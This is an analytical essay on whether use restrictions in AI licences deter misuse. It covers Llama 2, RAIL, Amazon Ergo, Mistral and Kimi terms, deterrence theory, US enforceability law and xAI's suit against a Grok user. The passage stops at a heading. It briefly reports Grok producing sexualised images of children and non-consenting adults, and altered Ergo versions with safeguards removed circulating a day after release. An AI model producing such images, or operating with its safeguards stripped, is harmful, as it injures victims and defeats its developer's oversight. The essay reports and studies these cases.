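# Which actors AI licence restrictions can deter, and which they cannot

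## What AI licences forbid, and whom the bans are meant to stop

An AI licence sets out what other people may do with a developer's artificial intelligence model. Ordinary software licences deal mostly with copying, changing and selling. Many AI licences also contain use restrictions, which forbid certain uses of the model, such as making weapons or malware. Companies that keep a model on their own computers and sell access to it put similar clauses in their terms of service. The full list of forbidden uses is usually in an acceptable use policy, which is binding because the licence or the terms refer to it.

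Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers a family of language models that Meta released for download in 2023, contains a typical list of bans. Users agree not to use Llama 2 for terrorism, fraud, spam, malware, "illegal weapons (including weapon development)" or "any other criminal activity". These terms seem unlikely to deter someone building a bomb, who already risks decades in prison and has little reason to fear legal action from Meta as well.

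Under activities that risk death or injury, Meta also bans the use of Llama 2 for military work, the nuclear industry and the running of critical infrastructure, transport technology and heavy machinery. Most of that work is legal. An engineer at a power company might want to try Llama 2 on grid control, and a company lawyer who read the policy would probably say no. The same opening words, "You agree you will not use, or allow others to use", apply to both the bomb-maker and the engineer, and much of the argument over AI licences comes from people thinking of only one of them.

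### How a ban comes to bind anyone

A developer's options after a breach depend heavily on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can monitor use and close accounts. Customers accept the terms of service to get access, and they keep it only while they comply. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) mentions two examples. OpenAI's policies at the time disallowed content for electoral campaigns. Microsoft offered its face-recognition service only to "customers managed by Microsoft", so it could choose its customers before any of them could break a rule.

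An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. The developer may see that somebody downloaded the files, but it cannot see how they are used or cut off a user by closing an account, so it has only the licence to restrict use. Copying another person's software normally requires permission, which the licence grants on certain conditions. Meta's policy treats access or use as agreement, so a Llama 2 user who writes malware has broken a promise to Meta and may also have lost the permission to copy the model. Lawyers doubt how far a court would enforce either the promise or the loss of permission.

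Drafters also want the restrictions to bind people who never deal with the developer, such as someone who downloads a version of the model that another user has adapted and posted. They use a flow-down clause, which obliges whoever passes a model on to impose the same restrictions on the next user. The clause resembles "copyleft" in open-source software, where anyone who builds on a program must release the new work on the same terms.

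Developers extend their restrictions to later users in different ways. Mistral AI, a French company, requires anyone who distributes a model under its research licence to include a copy of the agreement, and Mistral grants the recipient's rights itself. The recipient therefore has an agreement with Mistral, which does not have to rely on the distributor. NVIDIA's *License* page for one of its projects requires anyone who distributes the model to comply with the company's Trustworthy AI Terms. Meta's phrase "or allow others to use" makes the first user answerable for what later users do.

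Commercial hosts also pass licence terms on to their customers. Databricks, a data company that offers Moonshot's Kimi models, holds each customer responsible for following the terms and forbids customers to authorise anyone else to do what they may not do themselves. The first restrictions it lists protect commercial interests by barring customers from using Kimi to build competing products and from removing its legal notices. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* warns that models from other companies may come with the seller's own user agreement, so a customer can owe duties to both the host and the original developer. The terms reach later users only if each person in the chain copies the text, and licence terms often get lost as people reuse models.

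### What the lists contain

The best-known templates for use restrictions are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. The OpenRAIL-M version (M for "model") lets people use, adapt and redistribute a model as long as they avoid a list of forbidden uses. BigScience, the research collaboration that built the language model BLOOM, wrote an early RAIL.

The BigScience text is terser than Meta's policy. It forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", while Meta's equivalent covers anyone who engages in, promotes, incites or facilitates harassment, abuse, threats or bullying of individuals or groups. Google's policy for its Gemma models goes further, covering content that "may" promote harm, and gives examples. A cautious company lawyer would read the three texts quite differently, though all are plainly aimed at the same conduct. BigScience also forbids using BLOOM to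 predict whether a person will commit fraud or another crime. No lone criminal would want to do that, and the likely users are police forces, banks and insurers.

McDuff and colleagues (2024) sorted 77 clauses from seven licences and found that nearly all of them prohibit a use outright. Almost every licence covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. The researchers also built a website where developers could assemble a licence from ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined the 308 licences that people had made with it. Clauses against deception, lawbreaking and malware were the most popular. Clauses about death or bodily harm were the least popular, and the researchers guess that developers found it hard to imagine a text generator causing such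 harm. Most of the projects are small and the data end in May 2025, but the developers who chose their own bans seem to have been thinking far more about disinformation than about mass casualties.

### Are use restrictions spreading?

RAIL licences spread very fast for a while on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. They covered 1% of licensed models in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24.0% (41,700 models) in January 2024, when Llama 2's separate licence covered another 3,566. For 2025, McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models and reported that 12.1% had licences with use restrictions and 61.5% had open-source licences, which have none.

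Most of the 1.7 million models came with no stated terms. Just under 650,000, or about 38%, had a licence, so the 61.5% must be a share of the licensed models, not of the whole collection. If both percentages are shares of the licensed models, some 78,000 models carried use restrictions, which is less than 5% of everything on the site.

The researchers describe adoption as increasing, and the number of restricted models did nearly double from early 2024. But their share of licensed models fell by half, even though the 2025 category appears to be wider, since it includes every licence with use restrictions and not only those with RAIL in the name. Model counts are also a crude measure of adoption. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, was released with use restrictions, and when thousands of hobbyists adapt such a model and post the results under the original licence, one developer's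 decision is counted thousands of times. In January 2024, RAIL licences ranked second by number of models but fourth by downloads.

Individual developers have both dropped and added use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek attached them to its V3 model, then released R1 under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that has none. Stable Diffusion's developers dropped their restrictions and later brought them back. GeekWire reported that OpenAI chose another open-source licence, Apache 2.0, for the two open-weight models it released in 2025.

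Among the large open-weight releases of late 2026, only Amazon's Ergo has a full set of bans. Amazon (2026) released the model, which is meant for programming and office work, on 1 December. According to *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026), its acceptable use policy binds every user, and every copy must include the licence. The forbidden uses range from fraud to attacks on other people's systems, and users may not deliberately bypass the model's safeguards. Much of the rest concerns legitimate businesses. Anyone who uses Ergo for decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law must provide human oversight, testing and notices to the people affected. Amazon adds that it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, so a firm that builds a system for such a use bears the risk alone.

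Ergo's size also limits who can run it. The smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of the newest data-centre processors. A criminal group could rent those, but most of the users running their own copy will be companies with a legal department or at least a lawyer they can consult.

Mistral took a different course with Large 4, whose weights it published on 29 October 2026 under a short adaptation of the MIT licence. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, reports one real exception to free use, which is that a company selling access to models as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. The licence sets no further conditions on ordinary products, and users don't have to promise not to use the model for weapons or malware. The previous model, Mistral Large 3, was under plain Apache 2.0, according to the European Open Source AI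 Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry, so Mistral has tightened its terms, but the new restriction is aimed at competing hosts.

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, also uses its licences to protect its business. In July it added a clause for its K3 model, which Willison quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). A company that sells access to models and takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months, affiliates included, must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. The earlier K2 licence called for very large products to display the Kimi name. In November Moonshot published the weights of a stronger model, K3.1 Pro (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists another licence specific to that model. The K3 terms suggest what that licence may contain but do not confirm it.

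These commercial clauses suggest that developers expect a licence to work on companies they can identify. A company that sells access to Kimi has to advertise. When Willison wrote, seven providers were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own prices. Moonshot could use that listing to check which providers had signed, but it has no similar list of people who use Kimi to write malware.

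Both companies have worked on the model itself to counter malware, an approach that doesn't depend on anyone reading a licence. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data before it released K3.1 Pro's weights. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* reports that the model had an average refusal rate of 96.6% on malicious cyber requests, the highest the company measured among open models.

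Three releases are a small sample, and they leave out Google and Meta, whose Gemma and Llama families did much to spread use restrictions. Still, the falling share on Hugging Face and the choices of Mistral, OpenAI and DeepSeek suggest that use restrictions are becoming less common among open-weight models, though Amazon is a large and recent exception.

### The quarrel over what they achieve

The drafters of responsible AI licences think this would be a loss. Danish Contractor and co-authors made the case in 2022, proposing that developers use contract and copyright law to control what people do with a model. Contractor also co-wrote both McDuff papers, so they should count as the drafters' own account of their project.

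The drafters have in mind a developer who has built something useful and worries about what others will do with it. Without a suitable licence, that developer can only release the model with no restrictions or withhold it. A ready-made licence with use restrictions lets the developer publish the model and still object to certain uses. The drafters do not see it as a replacement for law. They expect governments to handle AI better in the long run, but legislation is slow, and some developers want stricter limits than their government has set.

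General laws are also poorly suited to dealing with the faults of a particular model. McDuff and colleagues give the example of a translation system that gets many words wrong, which is harmless in recreational use but dangerous for medical or legal documents. The developer knows about that weakness, but a legislator probably doesn't. The licence in this case should stop someone who means no harm, such as a hospital administrator in a hurry.

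The same paper reports interviews with four researchers and developers who had chosen such licences. They described a tension between wanting to release their work openly and the "concerns within the community" about its use. One spoke of a "need for people to think about how to use [models] responsibly". This interviewee hoped to persuade users, which a licence could do even if nobody feared a lawsuit. Four people is a very small sample, and all of them had already adopted the licences they were discussing.

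Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, and Kate Downing, a lawyer who specialises in software licensing, disagree, objecting that such terms burden law-abiding people and do nothing to stop wrongdoers. To comply with the texts above, a conscientious firm has to read the list, pay someone to interpret words like "facilitate", and give up projects that fall near the line, while a fraudster ignores the terms altogether.

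The free software tradition also objects on principle. The first of its four freedoms is to run a program for any purpose, and a use restriction contradicts that however well it works. The drafters accept this conflict. In their 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues also acknowledge "justified fears" that restrictive licences could slow research or leave people unsure what they may do. They present use restrictions as an option for developers and do not suggest that every licence should have them.

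When the two camps argue about whether bans work, they are partly talking about different people. The drafters write of "negligent or malicious uses", and the objection that wrongdoers ignore licences applies to the malicious ones. It applies much less to the hurried administrator. It also doesn't settle what happens with people who might do something forbidden if nobody seemed to mind, but would drop the idea if somebody did. Neither side estimates how many such people there are. If there are many, a ban could do more good than harm even though every professional criminal ignores it, but if there are few, Stallman and Downing are right about most of what matters.

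Ergo shows how hard it would be to measure how many people a ban deters. Amazon forbids users to bypass the model's safeguards, but one day after the release Cornelißen reported that altered versions with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face. The ban evidently didn't stop everyone, but people who read the clause and left the safeguards alone would not show up on the site.

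## How deterrence works, and what threat a licence makes

Deterrence means keeping someone from an act through fear of a sanction. The economist Gary Becker gave the idea its modern form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treated breaking the law as a choice like any other, in which a person weighs the gain against the punishment and the chance of getting caught. Becker thought this could explain crime without a special theory of criminal psychology or inherited traits.

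An offence brings a gain Y and, with probability p, a punishment equivalent to losing a sum f. Its expected value is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where U is how much the person values a given sum. Someone who values every dollar equally comes out ahead on average only if Y is larger than p × f. A 10% chance of a $1,000 fine should then deter that person exactly as well as a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine.

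The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Even a draconian penalty does little to deter people who think they will probably get away with a crime. The institute says this is partly because criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. Nagin's *Deterrence* later made the point more precise by specifying that the likelihood of apprehension deters more than the severity of the punishment that follows.

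People also learn how likely punishment is from what happens to them and to others. Stringer's *Deterring the Drunk Driver* found, in a representative sample of the US population, that people's own and second-hand experiences of punishment, and of escaping it, predicted how certain they thought punishment was. If the same holds for AI licences, someone who breaks one and goes unpunished will think punishment less likely, and so will anyone they tell.

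Most of this research concerns individuals and ordinary crime. Companies have lawyers who look up penalties, so severity may matter more to them than to individuals. But a developer that wants its terms taken seriously would probably gain more from writing to ten users who broke them than from increasing the damages in the licence tenfold.

### Why a forbidden use might not happen

Suppose a client asks a freelance marketer for two hundred fake customer reviews. The marketer uses a hosted chatbot whose terms forbid generating fake reviews. A month later, the provider checks its logs, finds none from that account and concludes that the ban works.

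A marketer who doesn't use a chatbot to write fake reviews has not necessarily been deterred by its licence. The marketer may have asked and the chatbot refused. This is denial, which prevents an act by making it impossible or harder, whatever the person fears. Or the marketer may never have asked, because writing fake reviews seemed dishonest. In that case the marketer obeyed out of principle and would have done the same with no penalty. The licence deterred the marketer only if they wanted the fee and gave it up for fear of losing the account or facing a lawsuit.

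Account closure is harder to classify because it can both deny and deter. If the provider had closed the account after the first ten reviews, the other 190 would be missing from the logs because the marketer was locked out. Closing an account denies the holder access, at least until they open another, and can also deter other customers who hear about it and want to keep theirs.

The differences start to matter when the marketer switches to an open-weight model. There is no account to close, and somebody has probably posted a version with the refusals removed, as happened to Amazon's Ergo within a day. The marketer still has the same scruples, but will fear the licence only if they believe its owner might enforce it. A developer that credits its terms with what its refusals achieved could therefore see more misuse than it expected after publishing the weights.

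Companies do present prevention and deterrence together. In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued the operators of Grok, an AI system that produces text and images, over sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes the company's reply, which lists refusals, software that screens every prompt and every image, action against accounts, and reports to the police. Refusals and screening would stop even a person who had no fear of punishment. Only the action against accounts and the police reports could deter anyone, and the reply does not show how much each measure contributes.

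### What a threat needs

A use restriction can deter someone only under certain conditions. The person must:

- know about the term
- expect the developer to detect a breach
- expect the developer to find out who they are
- be within reach of a court or a cut-off
- have something to lose
- have no easy way to switch to another model.

Many people do not meet the first condition. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) found terms attached to all 86 of the AI tools it examined, but notes that very few users read them. It cites an earlier study of online contracts in which 0.2% of internet users clicked through to the text. Few people will learn of a ban from the licence, though they can learn of it in other ways, such as from an employer or an on-screen warning.

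A provider can detect breaches on a model it hosts if it monitors how people use it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) is the fullest study of whether US courts would enforce these terms. Henderson and Lemley doubt that providers monitor users closely enough to enforce everything they forbid. Close monitoring also means reading private conversations, and it can't reveal some breaches, because an email written to steal a password can be word for word the same as a harmless one.

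Detecting a breach doesn't reveal who is responsible. Henderson and Lemley imagine a group that runs a disinformation campaign through a version of ChatGPT that requires no login, using private networks to hide its location. In their example OpenAI sues the group's leaders, which it could do only after someone had identified them. A court would also need jurisdiction over the leaders, which is hard to get when they are in an uncooperative country. It is harder still when the defendant is a foreign government, because governments are largely immune from such suits. A provider can cut off access across borders, but only to a model it hosts.

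People can stand to lose money, a job, a reputation or an account full of useful work. A marketer with a year of projects stored in a chatbot has more to lose than someone who signed up that morning.

The last condition concerns displacement, which happens when someone who has been blocked or threatened moves to another model, account or provider. A lawsuit quoted in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) alleges that a man chose Grok to make abusive images because it was less restrictive than other models. If that is right, the other companies' precautions changed which model he used but did not protect the victim. A ban can stop all misuse of one developer's model and still prevent no harm if an equally capable model with weaker terms is available.

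### Putting numbers on the threat

Most of these conditions fit into a formula, which is Becker's p × f with the probability split into steps:

expected sanction = chance of detection × chance of identification × chance of a sanction × loss

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The figures below are invented and serve only to show how the multiplication works.

| Who, and what they face | Detection | Identification | Sanction | Loss | Expected sanction |
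|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company, facing a lawsuit | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | $5 million | $300,000 |
| An anonymous user, facing a lawsuit | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | $1,000 | 5 cents |
| An anonymous user, facing account closure | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | $20 | $9 |

The company has a one-in-five chance of being detected, perhaps because a customer or former employee complains, and its identity is already known. If it reasons as Becker supposed, it will give up any forbidden project worth less than $300,000 to it. The anonymous user, reasoning the same way, will risk a forbidden use worth only ten cents.

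No single improvement would make the lawsuit against the anonymous user an effective deterrent. Certain detection would raise the expected sanction from 5 cents to $5, and certain identification alone would raise it to $1. Both together would raise it to $100, which might deter some people. Suing for $1 million instead of $1,000 would raise it to $50 in theory, but few people could pay $1 million.

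Account closure is a stronger threat than the lawsuit because a provider can close an account without knowing who owns it. The user loses only the price of another month's subscription and suffers some inconvenience. Still, this threat of $9 is 180 times that of the lawsuit and could deter someone who is merely curious, though it won't stop anyone who expects to make substantial money.

The formula is crude, and it treats certainty and severity as interchangeable, which Nagin's evidence contradicts. It therefore probably overstates how much rare but heavy penalties deter. It also leaves out the option of switching models, which changes what a person gives up by obeying but not the sanction. The probabilities that matter are the user's own estimates. A nervous beginner who imagines that someone reads every chat might put the chance of detection at 0.9, while a person who has broken the same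 rule fifty times will put it near zero.

### People already facing prison

For serious crimes, a licence is never the only threat. Economists usually trace the idea of marginal deterrence to Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), which first appeared in 1970. The original question was how to grade punishments so that an offender still has a reason not to commit a worse crime. If kidnapping carries the same penalty as murder, the law gives a kidnapper no reason to spare the victim. Applied to licences, marginal deterrence is the extra restraint that a sanction adds to the sanctions a person already faces.

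An extortionist who uses a model to write malware and expects a 10% chance of twenty years in prison faces an expected sentence of two years. The developer's contract claim adds little to that threat, because the developer almost certainly won't find out who did it unless the police do, and by then the extortionist is already on the way to prison.

By contrast, an engineer who wants to try Llama 2 on grid control, which is lawful, faces no legal threat except Meta's licence. The same may be true in practice for people who commit minor offences that the police seldom pursue. A licence therefore adds most to the legal threat where the criminal law doesn't apply or is seldom enforced, which is roughly the opposite of what its list of terrorism, weapons and fraud would suggest.

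The threat of a lawsuit for money also gives people too little reason to be careful if they cannot pay for the harm they might cause, because a court can take only what they have. The economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. Someone with $1,000 in reachable assets risks $1,000 whether the claim is for $10,000 or $5 million. The loss in the formula is therefore the smaller of the award and the person's reachable assets, which for many individuals are very small.

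Companies can be judgment-proof too. A start-up with a rented office and a few laptops may take a risk that an established manufacturer would refuse, and its owners can often let it go bankrupt and start again. Courts can also issue injunctions, which are orders to stop doing something. These don't depend on the defendant's wealth, but someone must be able to find the defendant and check that they have complied. The threat of prison deters people with no money, which is one reason to have criminal law as well as damages.

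### What a developer could take to court

The figures above were based on the assumption that a lawsuit had some chance of success. Henderson and Lemley examined the legal grounds one by one, mainly for the United States, and found problems with nearly all of them.

Copyright would be the most useful because it applies to anyone who copies the files, whether or not they agreed to anything. US courts have held that a user who breaks certain conditions of a software licence can be sued for copyright infringement. But Henderson and Lemley think model weights probably have no copyright, because the law protects what human authors create, and an automated training process sets the billions of numbers in a model.

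Copyright covers the ones and zeros of an ordinary program even though no human can read them, and a developer might argue that the same should hold for weights. Henderson and Lemley answer that those ones and zeros are a translation of code that a programmer wrote, while weights are not a translation of anything similar. They add that weights may count as a procedure or method, which US copyright excludes no matter how much effort went into it.

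A developer could instead claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. Most developers gathered that data from the web and own very little of it. They would also have to argue that a model contains the works it learned from, as authors suing them for infringement have argued. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but users can run the weights with a different program.

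When unofficial copies of Meta's Llama model appeared online, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to the sites hosting them. According to Henderson and Lemley, it gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices.

That leaves contract law. US courts generally enforce terms if the user clicked to accept them, and generally refuse if the terms were only posted somewhere on the website. Meta requires a click before an official Llama download, but someone who downloads a reposted copy with the licence missing may not have agreed to any terms. A flow-down clause, which requires anyone who redistributes the model to pass on the licence terms, gives the developer a claim against the person who dropped the terms, but doesn't bind someone who downloaded the copy without them.

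Even a valid contract can fail through preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. In the US, contract law is state law and copyright law is federal, so a court may throw out a contract claim that merely recreates a copyright claim. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and in 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim. Other appeals courts follow a 1996 decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, under which copyright law almost never overrides a contract, so a developer's chances may depend on where it sues.

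A licensor's chances in court depend partly on which clause was broken. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on training a competing model to do worst, because they are about copying. A court could more easily treat bans on malware, which concern public safety, and bans on impersonation, which concern privacy, as something other than copyright in disguise. But in 2024 a California judge, William Alsup, dismissed claims by X, the social media company, against a firm that had copied public posts, on the ground that X was trying to build a private copyright system. If other judges adopt that reasoning, Henderson and Lemley think responsible-use terms could face strong challenges too. For now, the clauses with the best legal prospects are largely those aimed at fraudsters and malware writers, who are the hardest people to bring to court.

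A developer that won its case might not recover much either. Contract damages normally cover the suing party's own losses, and a developer loses little when someone uses its model to cheat a stranger. The victim bears the loss but usually has no contract to sue under.

Computer-misuse law carries criminal penalties, but it is often hard to apply to licence violations. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation, and someone running downloaded weights on their own machine hasn't accessed anybody else's. For hosted models, the obstacle is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that the Act does not cover people who misuse access they legitimately have. A customer with a valid account who asks for something forbidden looks much more like such a person than like a hacker. That obstacle does not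 apply to stolen access, over which Microsoft has sued. Henderson and Lemley conclude that the Act offers developers limited help, and they say much the same of the law against breaking digital locks.

All of this matters less if users don't know it. Newman and Sawicki cite research in which people still feared terms that the law had made void. Midjourney, an image-generation company, once warned users in its terms that if they knowingly infringed someone's copyright and it cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Henderson and Lemley doubt that a court would have enforced this. The company removed it only after researchers testing such models complained of its chilling effect. The empty threat had apparently worked, but the people it deterred were trying to find faults in the model.

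### What developers have done so far

Henderson and Lemley, writing in 2025, knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over its use restrictions. Developers had done little more than suspend accounts. OpenAI, for example, banned the maker of a chatbot that imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips and was built for a group supporting him. It also threatened to ban users who tried to trick a model into revealing its hidden reasoning.

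The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion had obvious opportunities to go further. Its licences contained terms that would rule out making sexual images of people without their consent, and many people used it for that, but the developers sued none of them. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the owners of websites that offered such images, but under public law rather than the licences.

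Henderson and Lemley don't think cost explains the lack of lawsuits, since some of these companies are among the largest in the world. They suspect that developers doubted they would win. Developers may also have held back because an untested clause still frightens some people, and a loss in court would have shown everyone that they could ignore it.

The first known exception came in July 2026, when xAI, the company behind Grok, sued a South Carolina man, Terry Harwood, in a federal court in Texas. It accused him of using Grok to make sexual images of children in breach of its terms of service. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as "understood to be" the first that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’* (Brittain, 2026) calls it only one of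 the first over explicit material. xAI asked for unspecified damages and a permanent injunction.

The suit also shows a way round the problem of damages. According to Techdirt, xAI relies on an indemnity clause that makes users cover the company's costs if their conduct gets it sued. Harwood's victims were suing xAI, so it wants him to pay. Newman and Sawicki found indemnity clauses in virtually all the terms they studied, so other providers could try the same thing. An objection based on copyright would be weaker here than against Midjourney's clause, because the complaint is about child abuse, not copying.

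As a deterrent, though, the case is close to the worst example xAI could have picked. Police arrested Harwood in February, five months before xAI sued, on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Anyone thinking of doing what he is accused of already risks prison, public disgrace and the loss of most of what they own. Techdirt, a persistent critic of xAI's owner Elon Musk, suspects the company was mainly trying to shift blame before its own cases got worse.

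The case is also legally easy because Grok is a hosted model, the defendant is a named individual in the United States, and the forbidden conduct is a serious crime. A win for xAI would be some evidence that developers can enforce terms of service, but almost no evidence that they can enforce a licence against a stranger who downloaded their model's weights.

The complaint gives rare figures on everyday enforcement. xAI says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material, leading to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. The true rate may be higher, since investigations take time and several reports can concern one person. Even so, a user xAI caught was very likely to lose an account and quite unlikely, at least by July, to have been arrested.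 If xAI sued only Harwood, the chance of being sued by the company was roughly one in 52,000.

Difficulty identifying abusers may explain part of the gap. According to Silverman, Oregon alleges in its complaint that xAI had filed more than 135,000 reports since the start of 2025, but that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 because the rest lacked information they needed. In a separate suit, victims allege that xAI did not answer when police asked for details that would have helped identify an abuser. xAI has yet to answer either accusation in court. If both are true, xAI was detecting a great deal of abuse but losing most of the deterrent effect because it gave police too little information to identify the abusers.

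Grok's owner, Musk, may also have weakened the threat. During the wave of Grok "undressing" images in the winter of 2025–26, he asked for a picture of himself in a bikini and replied "perfect", according to Techdirt. He warned only later that people who made illegal images would "suffer consequences". A user following this at the time could reasonably have thought the company didn't mind.

In November the operator still described its response to abuse as action on accounts and reports to the police, and did not mention suing anyone. Losing the account remains the realistic penalty for most people who break a hosted model's terms, while most who break an open-weight licence face no realistic penalty yet.

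### Who responds to threats

Even a credible threat works only on some people. In *Identifying "Deterrable" Offenders*, Pogarsky (2002) asked 412 university students to imagine that they had been drinking and were deciding whether to drive home. He sorted them into three groups by their answers. Acute conformists would not drive drunk however light the penalty, because they have other reasons to obey. Deterrable people might drive drunk, but a likely or heavy enough punishment would change their minds. Incorrigibles would drive drunk regardless of the punishment.

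In the published summary, 62% of the students were deterrable, 21% were conformists and 8% were incorrigibles, which adds up to only 91%. The summary also gives 38% as the share who did not respond to threats. That fits the 62%, so one of the two smaller figures is probably wrong. The groups do seem to reflect a real difference, since the incorrigibles were the most likely to have driven drunk before and the conformists the least likely.

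These percentages may not hold for AI licences, because they come from students answering a hypothetical question about a crime that everyone knows is illegal and that police actively look for. The groups are more useful. A conformist needs only to hear about the rule, so a licence can work simply by informing them, and the developer's legal position hardly matters. Only denial can stop an incorrigible. The expected sanction makes a difference to the people in between. For licences, a deterrable actor is someone who is tempted to break a rule but would refrain if that sanction were high enough.

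Whether an actor can be deterred depends on the act as well as the actor, so it is risky to class all companies as deterrable and all criminals as incorrigible. *Examining the stability and predictors of deterrability across multiple offense types* (Bouffard, Exum and Niebuhr, 2018) applied Pogarsky's method to 428 convicted felons, asking about drunk driving, aggravated assault and robbing a business. The same person often fell into different groups for different crimes. Similarly, a hospital might never consider writing malware, yet be tempted to skip the human review that a licence requires for medical decisions. The threat of losing the model or facing a lawsuit would change its behaviour only in the second case.

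## Companies and universities

Suppose the hospital tempted to skip human review belongs to a chain with several thousand staff, and its IT department wants to use Amazon's Ergo to build a tool that decides which patients to see first. A procurement officer and probably a lawyer will check the tool before any ward uses it, and one of them will read the licence. The chain has a public address and property that a court can seize, so Amazon could easily find it and collect damages.

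Detection is the weak point, because Amazon cannot see what the hospital does with downloaded weights. But many other people can, and a breach could come to light if a nurse complained, an engineer left on bad terms, or a patient's lawyer obtained the design documents in a negligence suit.

Customers, investors and acquirers also check whether a firm complies with its licences. Large customers often make a supplier promise in writing that it has the right to use everything in its product. Investors ask about this too, and a company buying a software firm may pay a specialist to check the code first. A start-up that breaches a model's licence could therefore lose a sale or be bought for less, even if the model's developer never hears about the breach. This matters most for firms too poor to be worth suing, because many of them hope a larger firm will buy them.

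Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, expects businesses to comply with the licences of open-weight models because of the legal risk, but doubts that such policies do much to change the average individual's behaviour. These are judgements, since Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 different bans but did not observe whether anyone obeyed them. The paper does suggest that some developers omit use restrictions because a client's cautious legal team might recommend a rival model that has none. If so, those developers believe that the restrictions deter companies enough to lose them customers.

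### Why firms obey, and why they don't

*The Criminology of Regulation* (Simpson and van Rooij, 2026) describes a review of 33 studies that followed firms over time. Most of the studies found that offending was common, and a small number of firms seemed to account for a disproportionate share of the violations that regulators detected.

Punishment alone has a poor record of deterring companies. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) pooled 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime. Neither laws nor punitive sanctions had a significant deterrent effect when used alone. Regulatory policy did, though not in every type of study, and combinations of measures worked consistently. The researchers think regular inspections with some cooperation or education may have a substantial effect, but they expect a mixture of interventions to have the biggest. Scholz (1997) reports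 that factories became safer after US workplace inspectors penalised them, but that the size of the penalty made little difference. Severity may therefore matter no more to companies than to individuals.

An AI developer has no inspectors. It is in the position of a regulator that publishes a rulebook and never visits.

Robert Kagan and John Scholz, two American scholars of regulation, proposed in 1984 that firms break rules for different reasons. They had interviewed US inspectors and executives in businesses such as steel foundries, nursing homes and trucking, but did not claim that the sample was representative. Some firms calculate, and break a rule when it pays. Others break a rule on principle, because their managers think it unreasonable. The rest are incompetent. They intend to comply but lose track of what the rule requires or what their own staff are doing. Threats suit calculating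 firms, negotiation suits principled ones, and teaching suits incompetent ones. Kagan and Scholz warned that the wrong treatment can make matters worse.

Their scheme explains violations, but fear is only one of the reasons firms obey. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, picked eight pollution cases that had ended in heavy penalties. In one, a vice-president at a Denver electroplating firm had ignored 56 warnings over ten years and received a twelve-month sentence. The researchers then telephoned 233 facilities in the same industries and states. Only 42% of respondents recognised the case from their own industry. However, 89% could recall some penalty against another firm, and 63% said their firm had taken some action after hearing of one.

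Most of these firms were already complying. News of a penalty mainly reminded them to check their routines and reassured them that competitors who cut corners got caught. These are the firms' own accounts, given by telephone, and a manager is unlikely to tell an interviewer that the company obeys only when it has to. Thornton and colleagues think the firms behave like a motorist in a strange city who sees a speed limit sign and slows down without working out the odds of a ticket. They also quote Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War and reckoned that 20% of people would obey any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would go along as long as the 5% were caught and punished.

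A use restriction can benefit from the same habit. A company lawyer who reads "you agree not to" will usually advise against the use without asking how often the developer has sued. But managers may feel a duty to obey public law that they don't feel towards Meta or Amazon. Firms that comply also haven't yet seen a competitor lose in court over a use restriction, so they have no reassurance that violators are punished. If Bowles was right about the 75%, some of these firms may eventually feel foolish for complying.

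### Asking permission

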